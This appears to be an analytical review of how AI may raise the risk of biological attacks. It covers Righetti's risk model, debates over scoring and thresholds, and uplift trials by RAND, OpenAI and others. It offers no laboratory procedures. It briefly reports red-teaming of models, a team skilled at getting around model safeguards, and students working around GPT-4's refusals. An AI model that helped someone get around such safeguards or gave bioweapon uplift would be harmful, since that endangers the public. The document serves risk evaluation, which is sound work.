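The first four differ between groups. These are his estimates without further AI help, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Parameter | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: people with the money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
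| $L$: could do the laboratory work | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| $O$: would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| $R$: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

"Science graduates" here means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

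The estimates for $A$ come from counts of American degrees, scaled up to the world. The estimates for $L$ are much less certain. Righetti knew of no public test of how well non-experts do laboratory work of this kind, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. An earlier expert review had put success at 55–75% for highly skilled people and at most 5% for novices. His own survey of experts implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, while error rates taken from other technical work gave 13% and 0.02%.

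$O$ covers getting supplies, setting up a laboratory and escaping notice. It applies only to people who would already have succeeded in the laboratory. Such people are probably unusually capable, so Righetti allows for correlation between the steps by setting $O$ higher than he would for graduates in general (about 20%).

For $R$, he compared rare kinds of violence, including plots to assassinate American presidents, and the few recorded cases of people who sought biological weapons. The last two parameters are the same for all groups. $E$, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, is about 20% (10–40%). $D$, the number of deaths if it does, is 2.5 million (100,000 to 10 million), based on natural epidemics.

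Multiplying the central estimates gives about 97,000 people who could carry out such an attack. The chance that one of them does so in a given year is about 0.8%, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from its range, give 89,000 people (23,000–405,000) and also 0.15% (0.02–1.4%). (His summary table rounds some rates and labels $O$ as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", so its rows do not multiply out to these totals. His text also gives 50% for graduates' operational success where his tables have 26%, but 26% comes closer to the totals.)

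### What moves the risk from 0.15% to 1%

In the main AI scenario, AI systems cross two capability thresholds. The first is raising the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months from 1% to 11% in a controlled trial. The second is helping graduates write operational plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. Righetti doesn't claim that any existing system has crossed either threshold.

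He estimates that the number of capable people would then rise to 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million), and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1.0% (0.15–12.75%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). All these figures assume no new safeguards.

Besides the ten-point rise among graduates, Righetti assumes that AI doubles the laboratory success rate of PhDs, raises everyone else's to 1%, and doubles the willingness to try among people without a PhD, since more would attempt something they expect to work. The results below apply these changes one at a time to the central estimates.

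| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Willingness doubles among people without a PhD | 1.1% |

The trial result by itself roughly triples the risk. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions about people the trial would not include, or about motives, which it couldn't measure. The amount each change adds also depends on the order. Doubling willingness adds 0.45 percentage points in the last row, but would have added only 0.04 if it had come first, because so few people without a PhD could have succeeded.

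Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median for the yearly chance rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), and expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000). The six experts expected AI to make 350,000 people capable, far fewer than Righetti's 981,000. All eleven had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

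### Where the model is proportional

With everything else fixed, harm in this model is proportional to the number of capable people. Each percentage-point increase in graduates' laboratory success rate adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 11%. The risk therefore doesn't jump at ten points, which is just a convenient figure for a scenario.

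The steepness comes from changing several parameters together. He found that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths pass 100,000 a year. The experts he interviewed similarly described defences as layers with holes. No single layer stops every attack, and removing one does less damage while the others are strong.

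The headline scenario assumes that AI lowers both the laboratory barrier and the operational barrier, yet the calculation keeps the operational rate, $O$, at 26%. Righetti reasons that AI help with planning would raise $O$, but that the newly capable graduates would lower it by roughly as much because they would be less able than the few who could succeed before. If AI helped only in the laboratory, and $O$ for people without a PhD fell back to the 20% he suggests for ordinary graduates, the yearly chance would be about 0.9% instead of 1.1%. On these numbers, AI help with the operational barrier matters much less than the scenario's definition implies. It would matter more if suppliers and police became better at stopping people, because $O$ would then be lower without help and AI planning advice could raise it more.

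$L$ may also contain a response threshold related to how soon people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in at least a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. In his survey, the median estimate of graduates' chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. About 85% of the graduates' success therefore comes from the few who last at least six months. AI that made a persistent person somewhat faster would do little for the rest, who would still quit before they succeeded.

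Suppose AI halved the time required, so that people who worked for three months succeeded as often as those who now work for six, and people who worked for six months as often as those who now work for twelve. If people who last a year did no better than before, overall success would rise from about 1% to 1.7%. It would reach 11% only if about a third of everyone who lasts three months succeeded. Righetti likewise concludes that AI may have to help each person a great deal before it changes the total much.

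This also makes it harder to apply a trial's results to a population. Participants in a three-month trial may have reasons to stay, such as pay or supervision, that an attacker working alone lacks. If 11% of participants succeed, the share could be lower among people who are free to give up, since two-thirds of them would have stopped within three months. The few who carried on for a year might do better than the trial suggests, partly offsetting this. Righetti uses the trial's 11% directly as $L$.

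### Novices or trained people?

The case for watching novices rests on how many of them there are. Righetti estimates that science graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one, and he argues that AI makes less difference to people who can already succeed without it. If AI raised every PhD's chance of success in the laboratory to 100% and helped nobody else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only to about 0.6%. If it did this only for graduates, the yearly chance would rise above 3%.

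AI also changes who the likely attacker is. In the central estimates, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the yearly chance of an attack at baseline, although they are only a fifth of the people capable of one. In the AI scenario, their share of that chance falls to about a fifth, and graduates account for 60%. Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal when they shortened the chain.

One reason to watch trained people is that they should benefit from a better model before novices do. They know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and may lack only one or two things. If developers wait until novices succeed in trials, models may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. People who have attempted such attacks were also often trained. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the deadly 2001 letter attacks in the United States, was a professional researcher.

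An early sign among trained people is useful as a warning, but whether the group is too small to account for most of the added risk depends on $R$. Righetti's central estimate is that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, and his range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. At the top of that range, with the other groups unchanged, PhDs would account for about 70% of the yearly chance of an attack even in the AI scenario. The choice of whom to watch therefore depends on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

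The risk also depends on who gains more from the same AI system. On a bell curve, a rise from 20% to 40% among PhDs is a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, while a rise from 1% to 11% among graduates is a shift of 1.1. Righetti's scenario therefore assumes that AI helps graduates nearly twice as much as PhDs. If graduates shifted by only 0.6, they would reach 4%, not 11%. People who know less have more to learn from a chatbot, but they may also be worse at using its answers. Only trials that report results by skill group can show which effect is larger.

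Other critics object to the focus on individuals. According to almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, write that AI companies and those around them are "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They say that threats from states and terrorist groups get too little study as a result. Righetti answers that well-resourced groups can plausibly do much of this already, so AI adds less. He accepts that their use of AI needs separate analysis, and calls his estimate more of a lower bound on the total biological risk. His argument is also weaker when AI lets experts do something new. In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic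 rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic is deadlier.

The gap between novices and trained people also changes. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed as one of the field's "myths" the idea that the growing community of amateur biologists could give terrorists knowledge and tools. *DIY biology a risk in the making* responds that this kind of argument relies on a fixed gap between amateurs and professionals. Community laboratories bring the two groups together and run practical workshops, and university courses are free online. If the gap is narrowing, some people are getting closer to success without any help from AI, and more of them would be close enough to succeed with a later model's help.

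### Does intent limit attacks more than skill?

A more basic objection is that the number of people who could cause an epidemic hardly matters, because few want to. Most terrorists want attention for a cause rather than as many deaths as possible, and they prefer simple, familiar methods. A contagious disease would also kill their own side. Righetti estimates that tens of thousands of people could already carry out such an attack, but no terrorist has yet succeeded with a contagious disease.

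*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view, that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would be motivated if it became widely available. Some evidence supports this. Righetti notes that many people have cited difficulty to explain why such attacks haven't happened. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both the intent and the money, and turned to a chemical weapon after several failures with biological ones. But one cult is weak evidence of how many others would have tried if the work had been easier.

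The historical record is not enough to estimate the yearly chance of an attack precisely. If the chance were 1%, as in Righetti's baseline, the probability of thirty years without an attack would be about 74%. At 10% a year it would be about 4%, so a rate that high looks unlikely, though fewer people had the necessary skills thirty years ago. Rates well below 1% would fit the record even better. Not all foiled plots become public, and Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information could narrow the range more than outside researchers can.

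When few people want to cause harm, the curve of harm is lower, but its shape doesn't necessarily change. Doubling the number of capable people doubles the risk whether one in ten million of them would try in a given year or one in a billion, though the risk is much lower in the second case. The shape changes if people become more willing to try as the task gets easier. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success has much less reason to start than someone who expects three months and 20%. If willingness rose in proportion to the success rate, an elevenfold rise in graduates' success rate would multiply their contribution to the risk by 121. Righetti assumes that their willingness only doubles, so he multiplies their contribution by 22.

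## How is uplift measured, and how does the scoring shape the result?

Righetti's risk estimate depends heavily on the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work with AI help. Evaluators try to estimate numbers like this in five ways, which differ in what they count as the dose and the response.

### Five methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators put the questions to human experts and to the model, then compare the scores. The experts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues. In a February 2026 post for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, Righetti writes that until recently companies could help rule out risks by showing that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Then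 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because no one in the comparison uses the model to carry out a task.

In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous material out of a model and experts judge the output. Google, for example, asked specialists to judge whether two of its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once harmful content appears. The testers rarely find out whether anyone could use it, or whether a search engine would have worked as well.

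In a controlled trial of written plans, organizers randomly assign people to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI, set them a planning task, and have judges score the results. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison for difficult biology questions, giving participants up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Their novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds mostly did one task each under one condition. Participants also regularly recorded their best guess, so the researchers could see when further use of the models stopped helping.

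In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. They recruited 153 novices, defined as people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, and randomly assigned them to an internet group or an AI group. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for dangerous virology. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who measured them did not know who had used AI.

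Forecasters can also predict a trial's result and say how different results would change their view of the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people both questions before the laboratory results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

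| Method | Dose | Response | Rough cost and duration | What it can show of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark against experts | Strength of the model | Exam score | $0.4–2.9 million to build; quick to rerun | Many points, but for a model with no user |
| Red-teaming without a control group | One model | Experts' judgement of its answers | A small panel's time | One point and no baseline |
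| Controlled trial of written work | Access or none | Marks | Dozens of people; from hours to two months | Two points |
| Controlled wet-lab trial | Access or none | Steps and tasks completed | $1.9 million; eight weeks in the laboratory, over a year in all | Two points for each outcome |
| Forecasts | Any imagined trial result | Predicted success or risk | 77 people; two surveys three months apart | Many points, all of them opinions |

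The costs of the benchmarks and the laboratory trial come from Righetti, who worked on the trial himself.

A trial with two arms gives only two points on a dose-response curve, too few to show its shape. Hong and colleagues also looked for a relation between use and success within the AI group, where total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Heavier use did not clearly predict success, but participants chose how much to use the AI, so other differences between light and heavy users could have hidden an effect.

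Only the forecasts estimate expected harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that did at least $1 trillion in damage or killed at least 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of a future trial's AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The relationship is nearly linear, with each extra percentage point of laboratory success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. These forecasters evidently don't expect a threshold, though they had just overestimated the results of the earlier trial.

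### Three ways to state one effect

Let $p_0$ be the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it. Researchers compare them in three ways:

$$\text{risk difference} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The odds are successes divided by failures. At a success rate of 50% they are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or 67%. At 1% they are 1 to 99, and doubling them gives 2 to 99, or about 2%. The table applies an odds ratio of 2 to several baselines.

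| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1 point | 2.0 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 1.9 |
| 20% | 33% | 13 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 1.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.05 |

A developer could accurately describe the first row as either one extra novice in a hundred or twice as many novices. The same effect would look like no uplift in a small trial with a 1% baseline, but like a large uplift with a 50% baseline.

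If each new model doubles the previous model's odds of success, a success rate that starts at 1% rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and 56%. A plot of these percentages shows a slow start and then a steep climb, while a plot of the logarithm of the odds shows a straight line.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the risk ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparisons between tasks. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. In a small trial, that conclusion could easily be wrong, because a control group with a true success rate of 1% will often record no successes, and a single success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. The ratio also can't exceed $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the success rate without AI, so the fivefold uplift they give as an example of a safety concern is impossible whenever more than 20% succeed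 unaided.

Ratios of test scores are even harder to interpret, because they depend on whether the scores are corrected for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a rise from 30% to 50% is a ratio of 1.7. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing changes the scores to 5% and 25%, a ratio of 5. The risk difference is the most direct of the three measures for estimating harm, since multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes.

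### Pass marks, partial credit, floors and ceilings

A pass mark can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case. A model's hidden score rises smoothly with its scale $s$, as $z = a \log s + b$, but the evaluator records only whether $z$ exceeds a pass mark $\tau$. The result is therefore 0 for every model up to some scale and 1 for every larger model.

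In a group of people, the change is more gradual, but its apparent size still depends on the pass mark. Help that raises scores by half a standard deviation adds 19 percentage points to the pass rate if the pass mark is at the group's average without help, but only half a point if the pass mark is three standard deviations above that average.

Hong and colleagues had to change the pass criteria for two tasks. On the second day, they added an easier standard to a preliminary task because too few people were passing it and moving on to the others. After the study, they cut the required yield in another task to a fifth of the original, citing the limits of what participants had to work with. They made this cut before learning who had been in which group, so they could not choose a threshold to favour one group, but the choice could still affect how many people passed.

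Partial credit has the opposite fault and can hide a threshold. Suppose AI helps people get through nine steps of a ten-step task instead of five, but nobody can do the tenth. The average score rises from 50% to 90% even though nobody finishes. Something like this happened in the laboratory trial, where the AI group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps but was slightly less likely to complete the core tasks.

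Floor and ceiling effects flatten a curve at its ends. If a task is so hard that everyone fails it, the results won't show a real improvement in ability. If 95% of the control group succeeds, the measured uplift can't exceed five percentage points. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, and Righetti notes that models seem to beat most of them within months. Scores may therefore level off only because the benchmark lacks harder questions.

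### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers have already had this debate about model capabilities. In the early 2020s, several groups reported "emergent abilities", skills such as arithmetic that appeared suddenly as language models got larger. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring.

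If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$. The same multiplication makes long tasks hard. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits in a five-digit answer falls by one each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

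When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by how far each was from the right one, the jumps disappeared. They also set many more problems and found that the small models scored above chance, but their correct answers were too rare for a short test to detect. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

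Later work found that changing the scoring doesn't always remove the point at which performance starts to rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start as the models got better at predicting text. On the other four, which included professional exams and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the models' average prediction error fell to about 2.2. The same pattern appeared when Du and colleagues rescored two of the exams by the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Because performance climbed gradually after that point, the pattern looks more like a toxicologist's threshold than a step.

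*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of the same small model trained from different random starting points. Their results on addition fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so scoring thresholds could not be the whole explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticizes the 2023 paper's test for a jump because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing one.

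So scoring produces some sudden jumps, but probably not all of them. None of these experiments involved people using a model, so they can't show whether uplift has a threshold. They do suggest that scoring the same results in several ways is an easy check on any claim that it has one. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the claim is stronger if the jump still appears with different prompts and a different subset of tasks, and if someone can find a mechanism behind it.

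### When only a complete result is dangerous

Danger can rise suddenly even when a jump in uplift disappears under partial-credit scoring. If only a finished product can do harm, someone who completes nine of ten steps is no more dangerous that day than someone who completes two, so all-or-nothing scoring matches how the harm arises. The curve under that scoring is still steep, even though the 2023 argument explains why.

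Smoother scores can also be poor substitutes for the result people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that distance from the right answer barely separated easy questions from hard ones and tracked exact matches only weakly. Partial credit is still useful for detecting progress when nobody completes the task, but it doesn't measure how many people could succeed.

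Evaluators define even what counts as "complete". Participants in the laboratory trial did their tasks as separate exercises, with the materials supplied, and never had to combine them into one process. Someone who passed every task would still have been some way from a working result in the real world.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects a single yes-or-no outcome and recommends describing in detail how people use the AI, on the grounds that nobody currently needs a go/no-go answer from these studies. This seems wrong about developers at least. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

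If uplift studies inform decisions, someone has to choose whether to risk more false positives or more false negatives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against results that don't replicate. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept 0.05 and correct less strictly for multiple tests, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A trial that found uplift with a p-value of 0.02 would count as a warning under their threshold but be inconclusive under the stricter one.

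Vaccaro and colleagues also want anyone who claims safety to show that the effect falls within limits set in advance. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker than that. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large drop in success and more than a doubling.

### What a trial can miss

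A model's score can reflect its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of the questions but refuses a quarter of them at random. If evaluators count refusals as failures, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested models alone on one set of tasks, it scores 60%. A newer model that knew more and refused more could score even lower. Hong and colleagues had the developers' safety classifiers switched off, which suits a study of what the models can do, but a study of what the public can get from them would leave the classifiers on.

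Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to get the best help a model can give, also lowers results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third arm in which the AI works alone, partly to expose this problem. An AI can't do physical laboratory work alone, so that arm isn't possible there, but the laboratory results showed signs of the same problem. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Righetti isn't sure that it would have. He also notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial conducted soon after release will miss them.

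The models go out of date. Four frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and participants got some of them partway through, which kept the trial realistic but changed the dose. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models that most participants had used were well behind the best available.

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could push the results in either direction. Most laboratory participants were undergraduates, and half of the participants studied biological sciences. They had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would need to set up, but they could not work together, study at home or continue after eight weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, says that incentives may change performance dramatically. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-task participants by the hour with no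 bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to try hard.

Researchers also need to monitor the control group for AI use, since search engines now put AI answers above their results. Both research teams had to block or avoid these answers, and four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Each year it takes more effort to keep a control group off AI, and fewer people outside the trials use the internet without it.

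### What the early studies lacked, and what running a trial taught

Many of the first claims about AI and biological weapons rested on much weaker studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. In one 2023 study, three small groups of students used chatbots with no comparison group, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the sample size. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four studies the review tabulated. All four tested access to information, an early step in a process that also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The reviewers knew of no experiment that connected this access to the later steps, and they called for research on the whole process.

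These criticisms of method have held up better than the review's conclusion that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. The two studies that compared AI with the internet and reported a significance test found no significant uplift, but Peppin and colleagues had complained of small samples, and a null result from a small trial rules out little. The laboratory trial has since tested physical work against an internet baseline and published the results, though it too left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

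The first of five lessons Righetti drew from running the trial is that trials take too long to fit into commercial release schedules. He proposes running them perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model in between. He accepts that this works only if a release is more or less reversible. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

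He also found that skilled staff were scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so giving participants another model to use would add little. Some future studies will be harder, such as trials of expert teams working on new designs, where there is no established procedure to score them against. He leaves open whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world, and wants regulators to read them alongside other evidence. His last lesson, in the METR post, is that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show that it needs them will have no tested safeguards to deploy.

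## What have trials on planning and knowledge tasks found?

Two trials published in early 2024, which tested written work, found no significant uplift. Later trials, which used stronger models, found that AI raised scores a great deal, but the plans people wrote with its help still contained mistakes that would have made the plans fail.

### The first trials, with models from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and an AI model, with each using a different model. Members could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks writing a plan. Eight experts, four judging the biology and four the operations, scored the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

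The overall score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both parts to work. This gives a plan with one weak part a lower score than an ordinary average would. One AI team got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

The AI teams averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, with a p-value of 0.64. The published test result implies a 95% interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. This is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with a score anywhere near the 7 out of 9 in Righetti's AI scenario.

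Three extra teams tackled one of the scenarios with AI. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, which was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, had the best plan, with a score of 5.24. However, its plan did not go through the group discussion in which judges lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's result to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the AI, and concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than its access to AI. But with only one team per scenario and condition, differences between teams could easily have hidden an effect of AI.

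OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Expert graders marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

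On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster.

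The larger gain for experts fits the idea that trained people benefit first, but OpenAI also gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. However, around half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few of the experts did. The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version.

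In RAND's trial, too, one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that users went back to ordinary web search. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that readers should treat both studies as a guide to better research and not as conclusive. That still seems right, because flat results from small trials fit both a slow proportional rise in uplift and a response threshold that the models had not yet reached.

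### Novices with the models of mid-2025

The trial by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. It was a collaboration between the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and academic researchers. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Six sets consisted of written questions on subjects such as virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens and molecular biology methods. The other two required programming or long design exercises, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

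Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times the baseline. If the baseline is held at 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI.

The average conceals large differences between tasks.

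| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points |
| One of three biology coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

Everyone in both groups scored zero on another of the coding tasks, so the same models that added 61 points on one task added nothing on this one. If both tasks were steps in a single project, the second would be a bottleneck.

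The long virology exercise was the only set where AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other sets came from AI helping people find the right source, and a novice who already had it would gain less. The result is less clear because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

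All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the gains on the multiple-choice sets. On some questions, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list, and an answer counted as right only if it had no errors. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted how many changes would make each answer correct, the AI group was still ahead on all these sets and at every checkpoint.

The half-hourly checkpoints also show roughly how scores changed as participants used the same models for longer. On most task sets, the AI group's scores kept improving, while the control group's hardly changed. This suggests that a chatbot can give more help than its first answer provides. However, participants could stop when they felt they were no longer making progress, so the later scores partly reflect who chose to continue.

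Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, and the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time can't fully explain the novices' higher scores, because novices without AI had the same time limit and scored only 5.1% on virology troubleshooting. Still, the comparison doesn't show that AI raises novices to expert level, even on written tasks.

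The trial also had only ten people do the written sets, which is too few to tell much about how gains vary between novices.

### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On some task sets, AI working alone scored much higher than novices with AI. On the molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using several models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The models working alone answered in a single attempt, without worked examples. Novices would probably have scored higher by pasting in each question and copying the reply than by thinking it through.

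So the dose that people receive can be much smaller than the dose on offer. Suppose a novice ends up with the model's answer on a share $u$ of the questions and otherwise falls back on their own. If the model is right with probability $q$ and the novice alone with probability $b$, their expected score is

$$S = u\,q + (1-u)\,b$$

With invented values of 10% for $b$, 50% for $q$ and one-half for $u$, the novice scores 30%. A new model that is right 70% of the time would raise this to 40% if the novice used it in the same way. Learning to take the old model's answer every time would raise it to 50%, which is twice the gain from the new model.

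Poor elicitation makes a dose-response curve shallower than it could be. Uplift could therefore rise quickly without a new model if users gained experience or someone built a better interface. A forecaster who had plotted uplift only against model strength would not predict this rise.

The participants' notes give some idea of what went wrong. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Confidence was a poor guide: when novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they averaged about 45%. (Those without AI did worse still, at about 35%.)

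Novices with AI did outscore the best model alone on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard questions from many fields. They got 27.8%, against 21.1% for the model. But a few participants had found some of these questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the set early, and at least part of the advantage may not be real.

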